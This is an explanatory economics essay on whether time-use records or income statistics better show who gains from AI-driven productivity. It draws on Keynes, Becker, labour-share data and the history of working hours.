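# Measuring who gains from AI by time use rather than income

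## How gains from AI can arrive as money or as time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, program, translate and analyse well enough to shorten many of the tasks that people do for a living, and some that they do at home. When a task takes less time, somebody usually gains. The worker may get higher pay or an afternoon off, the owner a higher profit, or the customer a lower price. The gain can also be lost if the worker spends the saved time idle at a desk. Economists mostly use income statistics to find out who gained. A smaller group uses records of how long people work, paid and unpaid, and how much of the day they have left. AI has given practical importance to the old question of whether time records show the distribution of gains better than income statistics do.

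Policymakers mostly discuss who gains from AI in terms of money. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr saw a chance that AI would make workers more productive and help those on lower and middle incomes most. The alternative in his title is wider inequality of income and wealth. In November he told an audience at Yale that nobody knows how widely people will share the benefits, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). He thought much depended on whether competition turns AI into a cheap commodity or a few companies keep the returns. All of this concerns income, because statistical agencies build income figures largely from transactions, and people don't sell their own free time.

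### Statistics of money and statistics of time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a period, minus the energy, materials and services that firms use up in producing it. Almost all of it is either for sale or paid for by governments. Statisticians add a few things that nobody buys, such as the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves, but they leave out the meals people cook for their own families. Gross domestic income measures the same activity by adding up pay, profits and other earnings, and in theory the two totals are equal. The labour share is the part of that income paid to workers in wages and benefits.

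Labour productivity is output, adjusted for price changes, divided by hours worked. Hours worked include coffee breaks, paid travel between job sites and time when a machine is down, but not paid holidays, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the concepts chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook. The bureau gets most of its figures from employers, who report jobs and hours paid (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Technical notes*). To convert hours paid into hours worked, it subtracts paid leave, using survey data on the annual leave that employees earn and the sick leave they usually take (Eldridge, Pabilonia and Stewart, 2021).

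People often confuse average hours per worker with average hours per adult. Hours per worker are total hours worked divided by the number of people with jobs. Hours per adult are the same total divided by the number of adults, employed or not. A person who loses a job drops out of the per-worker average but lowers the per-adult average.

For the rest of the day, researchers use time diaries, in which a person accounts for one whole day, activity by activity, usually on the day after. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS), a yearly government survey, has collected them since 2003. Researchers sort the entries into paid work, unpaid household work (cooking, cleaning, shopping, care and administration that one could in principle pay someone else to do), education, sleep and other personal care, and leisure, which is roughly what remains, though studies define it differently.

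### Keynes's forecast

The classic claim that technical progress would give people more free time comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes calculated that capital growing at 2% a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he estimated that technical efficiency was growing by more than 1% a year. From this he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires annual growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1%.

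Keynes's argument that greater wealth would lead to more leisure depends on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that once people had met their absolute needs, they would prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. Most would still want a little work to stay contented, so he proposed that the remaining work be "as widely shared as possible", in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

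Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week contains two separate predictions, that people will take a large part of the gain as time and that they will spread the remaining work evenly. He saw that the second could fail through "technological unemployment", which arises when ways of saving labour appear faster than new uses for it, but he considered this a temporary maladjustment. Working hours have since fallen far less than he expected, but his essay still sets out clearly the choice between taking gains as money and taking them as time.

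### Ten workers and eighty hours

Suppose a firm has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour. Together they make 1,000 units a week, which sell for $20 each. Assume for simplicity that the firm buys no materials and its AI tool is free. It then contributes $20,000 a week to GDP, of which $12,000 goes to the employees and $8,000 to the owner. If AI lets the employees make the same 1,000 units in 320 hours instead of 400, the gain can arrive as money or as time, depending on how the 80 saved hours are used.

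| Outcome | Real output per week | Output per recorded hour | Hourly wage | Labour share | Hours per worker | Hours per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20,000 | $50.00 | $30.00 | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| (a) Everyone works 32 hours for the same weekly pay | $20,000 | $62.50 | $37.50 | 60% | 32 | 32 |
| (b) The owner dismisses two people | $20,000 | $62.50 | $30.00 | 48% | 40 | 32 |
| (c) Everyone works 40 hours and output rises | $25,000 | $62.50 | $30.00 to $37.50 | 48% to 60% | 40 | 40 |
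| (d) Everyone attends for 40 hours and slack grows | $20,000 | $50.00 | $30.00 | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| (e) Output rises and the price falls to $16 | $25,000 | $62.50 | $30.00 | 60% | 40 | 40 |

Hours per adult in the table cover only these ten people, and real output is valued at the old price.

With the shorter week, the workers take the whole gain as time, and GDP does not change. The hourly wage rises by a quarter but weekly pay stays the same, so a statistician who looked only at weekly pay would conclude that the AI had done nothing for them. Each worker's diaries for a week would contain eight fewer hours of paid work and eight more of something else. Official hours might miss part of the drop in work if the firm still reports 40 paid hours and lets people go home on Fridays without recording it as leave, because the bureau's conversion would then have no leave to subtract.

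If the owner dismisses two employees, GDP is still $20,000 and productivity rises by the same amount. The remaining employees keep the same hourly wage and hours. The owner gains $2,400 a week, and the two former employees together lose the same amount. Each former employee's time diary would show 40 fewer hours of paid work a week, and the other eight people's diaries would not change.

Suppose one firm cuts the hours of its ten workers by eight each, while another firm of ten lays off two people who worked 40 hours each. Average time outside paid work rises by eight hours across the original ten workers in both cases. Judged by average leisure alone, workers at the two firms would appear to share equally in the gains.

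In his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined an invention that lets pin makers double their output. In a sensible world, he wrote, they would all go from working eight hours a day to four. In the world as it is, some employers go bankrupt and half the men lose their jobs, though there is "just as much leisure as on the other plan". Russell thought the leisure would bring happiness if it were shared and misery if it came through unemployment. Economists now make a similar distinction between chosen free time, which a person would keep at their current income, and unchosen free time, which a lack of work forces on them.

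Diaries make the problem worse in one respect, because each person usually fills in a single day. Suppose the 32 hours are worked as four eight-hour days, with the days off staggered across the week. On any Tuesday, eight of the ten people are at work and two are not, just as after the dismissals. The ten diaries would show the same paid work in both cases. The survey can tell the two firms apart only by also asking people whether they have a job and how long they usually work, as ATUS does.

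If everyone stays at 40 hours and the firm sells 1,250 units at the old price, time records cannot show who gained, because nobody's diary changes. GDP rises by a quarter, and who gains depends on how the extra $5,000 is divided. If the hourly wage stays at $30, the owner keeps all of it and the labour share falls to 48%, as it did after the dismissals. If pay rises in step with output, the wage reaches $37.50 and the share stays at 60%. Income statistics are designed for this case and measure it well.

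In the opposite case, slack, the ten workers finish in 32 hours but stay for 40, because the boss expects to see them or doesn't know they have finished. Breaks and downtime count as hours worked, so official productivity stays flat and the AI appears to have had no effect. Economists call the idle time on-the-job leisure. A time diary might record it if the worker lists an hour of messaging friends, but not if the worker writes only "work, nine to five". Most people would also value an idle hour at the office less than one at home.

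If the firm cuts its price by a fifth, to $16, the gain goes to its customers. It sells 1,250 units for the same $20,000 as before, so its contribution to GDP is flat in current dollars but rises by 25% in real terms. The ten workers' dollar pay and time diaries don't change, so they gain only as customers. For a household that spends 5% of its budget on the product, the price cut is worth about 1% of its income.

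A firm can choose either of the outcomes with more output only if there is enough demand. Russell deliberately ruled this out by assuming that pins are already so cheap that hardly anyone would buy more at a lower price, which leaves only shorter hours, dismissals or idleness. Where buyers do want more, nobody has to lose hours. Dismissal can also lead to a better outcome after a few months. If the two dismissed workers find new jobs at $50 of output an hour, total output rises to $24,000 and the free time disappears.

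In practice, the firm also has to pay for the tool. If the AI company charges $1,500 a week, GDP is the same in every row, but $1,500 of the weekly gain goes to the AI company, which employs none of the ten workers.

### What the income statistics show now

Two measures show workers in the United States receiving a historically small share of income. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In the nonfarm business sector, labor's share was 52.7%, the lowest since that series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The two figures are not comparable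 because the business series leaves out general government, non-profit bodies and owner-occupied housing.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in workers' share of income, because most of the fall came before anyone had a chatbot at work. Phillips (2026) showed in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the business series reached 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

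The labour share can also fall while pay rises. Over the year to the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose 4.2%, or 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%, so the labour cost per unit of output rose 1.8%. The labour share is that unit cost divided by the price of output, so it falls if prices rise faster than 1.8%, even if every worker is slightly better off. Among nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 18.7% over the same four quarters.

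Productivity growth is strong, though a little less so than the headlines suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the quarterly gain from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9% within a few weeks, and the gain over the year from 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In the third quarter, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and profits rose by $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

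If American workers had taken the whole 2.4% yearly gain as shorter hours, with output per worker flat, a 40-hour week would have shrunk by about 56 minutes. Taking a gain of that size as time every year would bring the week down to Keynes's fifteen hours in a little over four decades. Instead, total hours worked in nonfarm business rose by 0.2% over the year and output rose by 2.6%, so in the aggregate the gain went into output.

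The aggregate 0.2% could come from more people working shorter weeks or from fewer people working longer ones, and it includes any slack. These series also don't separate AI from other causes of growth in output per hour, and the labour share combines a chief executive's salary with a cleaner's wage without accounting for the hours each works.

The national accounts leave out unpaid time. If an AI assistant lets a parent complete a benefits application in one hour instead of four, the accounts do not change. If the parent instead used to pay an adviser $200 to do it, GDP falls by $200, and the household saves that money but spends an hour on the application.

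## What hours and leisure can reveal about well-being: the theory

A parent who spends an hour on a benefits form instead of paying an adviser $200 gives up whatever else they could have done with that hour. Economists usually value the hour at what the parent could have earned in it, an approach that comes largely from Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). Becker pointed out that the working week had fallen below fifty hours in most countries, less than a third of the time available, yet economists gave working hours far more attention than the rest.

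### Time as something people spend

In Becker's theory, people get satisfaction from what they make by combining purchases with their own time, not directly from the purchases. An evening at the theatre takes actors, a script, a building and the playgoer's time, so its full cost is the ticket plus whatever the playgoer could have earned in those hours. Households have limited money and limited time, and Becker merged the two limits into one because anyone who can work an extra hour can turn time into goods.

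The merged budget is simplest when an hour has the same value in every use. All time outside paid work then collapses into a single quantity, leisure, and Becker's theory reduces to an older one that Lionel Robbins published in 1930, as Heckman explains in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker* (2014). Let T be the hours a person has each week after sleep and other personal care, l their leisure, w their hourly wage, and y any income that doesn't depend on work, such as dividends or benefits. Their weekly consumption c is then

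c = w(T − l) + y

Moving the leisure term to the left gives c + wl = wT + y. The right-hand side is full income, which is what a person would earn by working every available hour, plus income from other sources. Someone with 100 available hours a week, an hourly wage of $20 and no other income has a full income of $2,000 a week. If they work 40 hours, they spend $800 of it on goods, and the remaining 60 hours count as $1,200 spent on leisure. Leisure in this model includes housework, so it is broader than leisure in most time-diary studies.

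A higher wage encourages people to take more time off because they are richer, but also to take less because each day off costs them more in lost pay. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Doing the best you can* illustrates this with a student who has a ten-week summer break and can work in a shop for $90 a day. With typical preferences, the student takes 34 days off and works 36. A gift of $1,000 would raise the days off to 39, because the student is richer and a day off still costs $90. A job at $130 a day would lower them to 30. The income effect of being better off would on its own raise the days off to about 41. But each day off now costs $130, and this substitution effect more than cancels the increase. In the model, a higher wage always leaves people better off, but their working hours can rise or fall.

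Time saved at home has the opposite pair of effects. When chores and errands take less time, activities that use a lot of time cost less in forgone earnings, which draws people away from paid work. But people are also better off, and if they want more goods they have to work for them. Theory alone cannot show whether an AI system that speeds up household paperwork will lead parents to work more or less. Becker's example of time saved at home was shaving. Conventional measures showed little productivity growth in American barbers' shops after 1929, but over the same years men bought safety and electric razors and stopped travelling to a shop and waiting their turn, a saving that the figures for barbers leave out.

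### The same hours after a gain and after a loss

To get numbers out of the model, suppose a person's satisfaction, or utility, is

u = ln c + b ln l

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra dollar or hour add less than the one before, and b is the weight the person puts on leisure. An extra hour of leisure adds b/l to utility. An extra hour of work brings in w dollars, each worth 1/c, so it adds w/c. At the best choice the two are equal, which gives c = wl/b. Putting this into the budget gives

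l = [b/(1 + b)] × (wT + y)/w

The person spends a fixed share of full income, b/(1 + b), on leisure. Hours worked are whatever is left of T:

h = (T − b·y/w)/(1 + b)

CORE Econ's *Mathematics of income and substitution effects* solves the case with b = 1 and a 24-hour day. The table uses T = 100 and b = 1.5, so a person spends 60% of full income on leisure. Its last column gives the weekly consumption that would leave the person equally well off if they had to work 40 hours.

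| Situation | Wage | Other income per week | Hours worked per week | Consumption per week | Equally good consumption with a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | $0 | 40 | $800 | $800 |
| Dividend of $400 | $20 | $400 | 28 | $960 | $1,262 |
| Wage halves, benefit of $200 | $10 | $200 | 28 | $480 | $631 |
| Wage rises by half | $30 | $0 | 40 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The dividend could come from a fund that shares out the profits of AI companies, and the halved wage could belong to a translator whose clients now use AI for most of their work. The dividend recipient and the translator both cut their week from 40 hours to 28, gaining 12 hours of leisure. The recipient is much better off, while the translator's utility falls from 12.83 to 12.59. Utility units have no meaning on their own, but the loss is as bad as a pay cut from $800 to $631 with no change in hours.

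Consumption changes in the same direction as well-being in both cases, but it leaves out the value of the extra time. The dividend recipient's consumption rises by 20%, but the last column shows a gain worth 58%. The translator's consumption falls by 40%, but the last column shows a loss worth 21%.

The worker whose wage rises by half gains as much as a 50% raise suggests but works the same hours. Being richer would lead them to take about 10.6 more hours off, but an hour off now costs more, and because the model uses logarithms, the two effects cancel exactly. Economists who want to explain the long decline in working hours choose preferences that make hours fall as incomes grow. Leisure can also fall as people become better off. If the dividend recipient's wage then rises from $20 to $30, they work 32 hours instead of 28 because an hour off has become more expensive.

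### The argument for leisure over income

*The Value of Time Matters for Temporal Justice* (Tyssedal, 2021) compares Lou, whose talents let her earn a normal weekly income in ten hours, with Norma, who needs forty. Their incomes are equal, but Lou has 30 more hours a week to do as she likes. Full income would capture the difference. If normal pay is $800 a week, Lou's full income is $8,000 and Norma's is $2,000. Statisticians rarely compute full income, but a time diary shows the difference directly.

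The case for using leisure rather than income to measure well-being rests on three claims: everyone has the same 24 hours, nobody can hoard time as they hoard money, and hours can be compared across years without a price index.

Goodin, Rice and colleagues (2008) argue in *Time and money* that an hour is the same for everyone everywhere, so it is a natural unit for comparing people, and that everyone needs time for whatever they want to do. Time is also always scarce. In his Nobel lecture, Becker pointed out that economic progress multiplies goods and lengthens lives but can't lengthen the day, so time becomes more valuable as goods become abundant.

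In *Freeing Up Time* (2017), Goodin, who co-wrote the earlier book, called the equality of clock time a "cruel joke". Some people live longer than others, he wrote, and most have to spend much of their time working for an employer to survive. People without washing machines need more hours for the same laundry, and lone parents have far less time to themselves than couples without children. Tyssedal adds that hours differ in what people can do with them, and borrows two examples from the philosopher Julie Rose: a shop worker whose free time falls when everyone else is at work, and a live-in housekeeper whose free time comes in scraps between tasks. Both have a fair number of free hours but are badly off for time. An hour is the same length for everyone, but that isn't enough to support using hours to compare well-being.

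Growth in average leisure is harder for a few people to capture than growth in average income. If everybody works 40 hours a week, no one can gain more than 40 hours of leisure by working less, so average leisure can rise by an hour a week only if at least one person in forty gains leisure. A single person could, in principle, receive the whole of a rise in average income.

People can buy each other's time, though. A lawyer who earns $200 an hour can pay for ten hours of cleaning at $20 an hour with one hour of work. Rtischev (2018), in *Net Buyers and Sellers of Labor*, modelled an economy in which people start with unequal wealth and trade their labour. The trade narrows the gap in wealth but opens a gap in leisure, so inequality would appear to grow if measured by leisure alone and shrink if measured by wealth alone. People can also save money to buy leisure later. With the numbers used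 above, a person with a $20 wage stops working once other income reaches about $1,333 a week.

Measuring well-being by time use appeals to people who distrust inflation statistics because hours need no price index. To compare real incomes across decades, statisticians have to judge how much better a new phone is than an old one, whereas the length of an hour doesn't change. In *Towards a Framework for Time Use, Welfare and Household-centric Economic Measurement*, Coyle and Nakamura doubt that price-adjusted spending still tracks welfare in an economy full of digital services, and they see time use as part of the remedy.

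But the quality of an hour of leisure also changes. Nordhaus (2009), in *Measuring Real Income with Leisure and Household Production*, points out that technology changes how pleasant time is: television sets improve, air travel gets worse, and anaesthetics make surgery less painful. Coyle and Nakamura describe how a smartphone makes a dull wait more like leisure.

Nordhaus shows that the value of an hour drops out of the calculation if technology never changes how much people enjoy their time and people choose their hours freely. Growth in real income is then roughly an average of productivity growth in paid work and in unpaid household work, weighted by the hours people spend on each. Americans spent 3.5 hours a day on paid work and 3.8 on unpaid work between 2003 and 2006, so productivity growth in housework would count about as much as the same growth in paid work. But he couldn't think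 of measurements that would do much to test his assumptions. Leisure has no price from which statisticians could infer something about its quality, as they can with goods.

Another problem with raw leisure is that an ambitious banker who chooses to work 70 hours a week would count as deprived. Goodin and colleagues avoid this by measuring discretionary time, the hours left after the minimum a person needs for personal care, housework and earning a poverty-line income at their own wage. Goodin reports that in the United States, people in childless couples with two earners have about 94 such hours a week and single parents have 51. The Swedish figures are 95 and 70.

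Measuring discretionary time brings money back in, because the measure depends on wages and a poverty line. It can also miss a loss. If the poverty line in the numerical example is $400 a week, the worker at the starting point must work 20 hours to reach it. So must the translator, who has $200 of benefits and earns the other $200 at $10 an hour. Both have 80 discretionary hours, although the translator is clearly worse off.

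### When people cannot choose their hours

The calculations so far assume that people choose their own hours, but many can't because employers often offer only full-time jobs. Suppose the person with the $400 dividend must work either 40 hours or none. If they quit, they would have only $400 a week to live on, so they stay at 40 hours and consume $1,200. Their time diary doesn't change, and they receive the whole gain as money. By the measure in the table's last column, being able to work 28 hours instead would be worth $62 a week to them.

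Now suppose the worker at the starting point loses their job and receives a benefit of $200 a week. Their leisure rises from 60 hours to 100, the most the model allows, but they are only as well off as if they worked 40 hours and lived on $430. In the model, an extra hour of leisure is worth b·c/l dollars, which falls from $20 to $3 when they lose the job. Becker had noticed that unemployed people fish and watch television more because they give up little income by doing so.

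Schreyer and Diewert (2014), in *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards*, argue against valuing the leisure of an unemployed or retired person at their own market wage, because that wage is a sensible price only for people who can sell another hour of work. For everyone else, they would use the cost of hiring someone to do household work.

Researchers can also ask people directly how much pay they would give up for time. The economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais did this with randomised offers of different wages and hours. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a model of how workers cope with rapid adoption of AI, uses their estimate that time without a job is worth 58% of what the person would earn working full-time. It also tests 30%, in case the estimate doesn't hold for other workers, and 72% as an upper benchmark.

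Long hours may not be a free choice. Across ten rich countries in the twentieth century, average working hours tended to be longer where the richest 1% took a larger share of income, according to CORE Econ. People may work more to keep up with the rich, or they may have too little bargaining power to refuse the hours their employers want. In both cases, a 50-hour week is weak evidence of how much the worker values leisure.

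### Work people value, and the price of an hour

The model treats work only as a way to earn. Coyle and Nakamura point out that even a job that gives little satisfaction brings social ties and status, and that people look for meaning in paid work. If so, the worker who lost the job is worse off than the $430 suggests, and someone who enjoys the work would gain less from a shorter week than the table implies.

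Valuing leisure at market wages counts an hour off for a lawyer who earns $200 an hour as much as ten hours off for a cleaner who earns $20. If the lawyer gains one hour of leisure a week and nine cleaners lose one each, the total value of leisure rises by $20. Yet if they all work 40 hours and have the preferences used above, an extra hour adds the same amount, b/l or 0.025, to each person's utility. The lawyer would pay more for it only because a dollar matters less to someone who spends $8,000 a week. Coyle and Nakamura suggest asking people how much time, rather than money, they would give up for something, since income skews the answers about money. Anyone building accounts that value leisure has to choose between using each person's own wage and using one price for everybody.

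## Working hours since the nineteenth century

In theory, a higher wage can lead people to work more or to work less. Over the past century and a half, wages have multiplied, and workers in rich countries now work far fewer hours. This is the best evidence that people take part of a productivity gain as time off work. But hours per worker fell much more than hours per adult, and the low-paid, who once worked the longest days, were working the shortest by the end of the twentieth century.

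### Hours per worker since 1870

In 2007 the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns published a series of annual hours per worker from 1870, based on historical records, national accounts and, from 1950, the international Total Economy Database. Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) extends the series with a newer version of the same data. In 1870 workers in most of the countries that industrialised early worked more than 3,000 hours a year, or 60 to 70 hours a week for 50 weeks. By the 2010s annual hours had fallen by nearly 60% in Germany, to under 1,500, and by about 40% in Britain. The fall was slow until 1913, fastest between 1913 and 1938, and uneven between countries after the Second World War.

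A typical American worked ten hours a day, six days a week, in the 1880s. By 1920 this had fallen to eight hours a day, six days a week, and by 1940 to eight hours a day, five days a week. After that, most of the reduction came from holidays, sick leave and earlier retirement, so counting only the hours in a normal working week would leave most of it out. Dutch workers had four days of vacation and public holidays a year in 1870 and almost 38 in 2000.

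The early figures are rough, and some exaggerate the fall in working hours. One common estimate of the American working week in 1900 is 58.5 hours, but it leaves out farm and government workers, who made up 40% of the workforce and averaged shorter weeks. Including them lowers the estimate to 53 hours.

The usual source for recent years is the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its figures include paid and unpaid overtime and second jobs, and exclude holidays and sick leave. In 2023 the average worker worked 1,343 hours in Germany and 2,207 in Mexico, according to the country ranking *Hours worked*. The OECD warns against comparing countries' levels in this way, because countries collect the data differently, and recommends using the figures only for trends.

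### Hours per adult

Ramey and Francis (2009) estimated how the whole US population spent its average week from 1900 to 2005. For paid work, they used the economist John Kendrick's estimates of total hours, which include unpaid work on family farms, and from 1959 they used the government's household survey. They added the hours of the armed forces and divided the total by the number of people aged 14 or over. For school, they multiplied enrolment by days attended and by daily hours of class and homework. They estimated household work from diary studies, the oldest from 1912. They defined leisure as what remained of the 168-hour week after subtracting these three activities, 77 hours for sleep, meals and washing, and an allowance for commuting. Leisure included playing and talking with children but not other child care.

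The average worker's week shrank by almost 16 hours over the century, from 53 to under 38. Weekly paid work per person fell by less than five hours, because the share of people aged 14 or over with jobs rose from 55% to 64%. The table gives Ramey and Francis's estimates of average weekly hours per person in 1900 and 2005.

| Age | Paid work | School | Household work | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
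| 14–17 | 20.7 → 2.9 | 6.3 → 24.0 | 12.3 → 7.5 | 49.0 → 54.0 |
| 18–24 | 29.4 → 20.9 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 20.1 → 16.5 | 37.6 → 42.6 |
| 25–54 | 29.6 → 31.3 | – | 26.0 → 24.3 | 32.5 → 32.2 |
| 55–64 | 26.8 → 23.1 | – | 24.2 → 24.1 | 37.4 → 41.5 |
| 65 and over | 19.3 → 4.2 | – | 21.8 → 24.7 | 47.9 → 61.7 |
| All 14 and over | 27.7 → 23.0 | 0.8 → 2.7 | 22.8 → 22.2 | 36.9 → 40.6 |

Between 1900 and 2005, output per hour rose ninefold, but the total work done by people aged 25 to 54 barely changed. Their paid work increased slightly, because women's rose from 7.9 to 26.1 hours a week while men's fell from 49.4 to 36.8. Women's household work fell from 50.4 hours a week to 31.1, and men's rose from 3.7 to 17.3. Paid and household work together went from about 58 hours a week to 57 for women and from 53 to 54 for men. Teenagers replaced paid work with school almost hour for hour. Older people stopped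 working, and their leisure grew by about 14 hours a week, far more than any other age group's.

Average leisure grew by only 3.7 hours a week in 105 years. It had grown by twice that much by 1980, but people then lost half of that gain. People also gained a great deal of leisure by living longer. Ramey and Francis calculated that an American born in 2000 can expect 49% more hours of leisure after age 14 than one born in 1890, but leisure's share of life rose only from 23.5% to 25.6%.

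The gain of 3.7 hours is less certain than the direction of the changes. When Ramey and Francis changed their weakest assumptions about the early decades as much as they thought possible, their estimate of leisure before 1920 fell by three hours, which would nearly double the gain. *Where Did All the Leisure Go?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported that their 2006 draft had found leisure per person about the same as in 1900. Studies that count more child care as leisure find larger gains since the 1960s.

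### How the low-paid came to work fewer hours than the high-paid

Costa's *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day* (1998) compares the daily hours of American workers at different wages. According to *Shorter Hours Raise Living Standard of the Poor* (1998), an NBER summary of her research, the lowest-paid tenth worked nearly 11 hours a day in the 1890s and the highest-paid tenth almost 9. By 1973 the differences were small. In 1991 the lowest-paid worked about 7.5 hours and the highest-paid about 8.5.

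Before this reversal, long hours among the poor narrowed the gap in income. Costa found that by 1991 differences in hours were widening it, and accounted for 26% of the gap in weekly earnings between the top and bottom tenths of men. If the best-paid tenth earned four times as much per hour as the worst-paid tenth, they would take home about 3.3 times as much per day with the hours of the 1890s and about 4.5 times as much with those of 1991.

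*The Expanding Workweek?* (Kuhn and Lozano, 2008) showed that long hours became more common among well-paid American men, particularly in the 1980s. Between 1979 and 2002 the share of men who usually worked 50 hours or more rose by 14.4 percentage points in the best-paid fifth and fell by 6.7 points in the worst-paid fifth, according to NBER's *Why High Earners Work Longer Hours* (2006), which summarises an earlier version of the study. The worst-paid fifth were still more likely than the best-paid to work such hours in 1983, but by 2002 the best-paid were twice as likely as the worst-paid to do so.

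Kuhn and Lozano's explanation is that employers began to reward long hours more. In the early 1980s a salaried man who worked 55 hours a week earned 10.5% more than a similar man on normal hours, and by the early 2000s he earned 24.5% more. Pay for a 40-hour week hardly changed over the same period. An hour off therefore meant giving up more pay, but these men were no richer at their old hours, so in the labour-supply model the substitution effect had almost no income effect to offset it.

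In the 1890s, leisure and income would have given the same ranking of who was well off, but a century later they gave opposite rankings. Costa takes the optimistic view that wage figures understate how much the lives of the lowest-paid improved, because their working day shrank by more than three hours while that of the highest-paid shrank by perhaps half an hour.

She must be partly right, because a ten- or eleven-hour day on low pay was hardly a free choice. But some of the later fall in hours came from a lack of work. Kuhn and Lozano found that men who had not finished high school were increasingly leaving the workforce or working fewer hours.

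The same pattern is stronger when people are grouped by education. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, combined household surveys from 80 countries, most of them from around 2005. In the high-income countries, people aged 25 or over who had not completed secondary school averaged 12.2 hours of paid work a week, fewer than any better-educated group. Many of them were old, which explains part of the difference. Still, a measure of advantage based only on free time would rank the least-educated people in rich countries near the top.

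### Why hours fell

Costa doubts that laws did much to shorten the working day in the United States. It fell from ten hours to eight between 1890 and 1919, while real wages rose by 43%. Until the 1930s, the laws that limited hours applied mostly to women and to a few men in dangerous industries. This may not hold for other countries. *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (Henning 2019) draws on New Zealand's history to dispute Huberman and Minns's case against using government policy to shorten hours.

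The main alternative is that people wanted more time off as they grew richer. The last section's numerical example cannot produce this effect, because its logarithmic preferences leave hours unchanged when wages and other income grow together. Macroeconomists mostly use such preferences, largely because American hours per adult showed no trend after 1950. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) argues that macroeconomists generalised from an exception. Across 25 countries, hours per person fell by about 0.46% a year between 1870 and 1998, though most of the earliest figures are extrapolations.

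Boppart and Krusell asked what preferences would make people choose steady growth in consumption and a steady fall in hours when productivity grows at a constant rate. They proved that utility must take the form

u(c, h) = [(c · v(h · c^(ν/(1−ν))))^(1−σ) − 1] / (1 − σ)

or its logarithmic version when σ is 1. Here c is consumption, h is hours worked, σ governs how quickly extra satisfaction diminishes, and v is a function that falls as its argument rises. The new element is ν (the Greek letter nu). If ν is zero, the formula reduces to the standard preferences. If ν is positive, an hour of work becomes more of a burden as consumption grows, so the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect. When productivity is multiplied by γ, hours are then multiplied by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν).

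Productivity has grown about 2% a year while hours have fallen about 0.4%, so ν is about 0.2. People have taken roughly a fifth of productivity growth as time and four-fifths as goods. If AI doubled output per hour and people responded as they have in the past, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 35 hours and consumption would rise by 74%.

This estimate describes a trend in averages, and two findings don't fit it easily. The first is the reversal between rich and poor. If higher wages lead people to work less, the highest-paid should work the least, but in the United States they no longer do. Boppart and Krusell reply that the evidence is mixed, and that people may work long hours while their pay is temporarily high or differ in how much they mind effort.

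Adults work 28.5 hours a week on average in the poorest third of countries, 22.2 in the middle third and 18.9 in the richest, according to Bick and colleagues. This fits the idea that people take more time off as they get richer. But three-quarters of the gap between the poorest and richest countries comes from the share of adults who work, and only a quarter from hours per worker, whereas Boppart and Krusell attribute essentially all of the historical fall in working hours to hours per worker. Pensions probably explain some of the difference, since people aged 55 or over work 21.8 hours a week in the poorest countries and 7.6 in the richest.

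Bick and colleagues also compared paid employees in 46 countries to test whether people in poor countries work long hours because their own wages are low or because of something about the country. Hours were lower in more productive countries, but most of that relationship disappeared once the researchers took account of each person's own wage. Within most countries, too, better-paid people worked fewer hours, but in the richest countries they worked more. Bick and colleagues suggest that generous welfare states may discourage low-wage workers there from working long hours or at all.

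### Europe and the United States since the 1970s

Rising incomes do not fully explain changes in working hours, because the United States and western Europe both grew richer but their hours did not fall at similar rates. American hours per person of working age were about as high in 2013 as in 1950, while those in Germany and France fell much faster than in the average country. Between 1985 and 2016, hours per worker fell by 16% in Germany, 9% in France and 3% in the United States, according to OECD data in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, which are more comparable between countries, American adults worked an average of 24.4 hours a week and French, Italian, Spanish and Belgian adults about 16.

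The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain the gap, and Richard Rogerson made a similar case. A tax on earnings makes an hour off cheaper. If the government returns the revenue as benefits and services, people are no poorer on average, so no income effect pushes them back to work. The last section's model shows how strong this can be. With 100 available hours, a leisure weight of 1.5 and a tax rate τ whose revenue the government pays back in equal sums, hours worked are

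h = 100(1 − τ)/(2.5 − τ)

In the model, a tax rate of 40% gives a working week of 28.6 hours, and a rate of 60% gives 21.1 hours, about a quarter less. This result depends on people responding more strongly to taxes than studies of individuals usually find.

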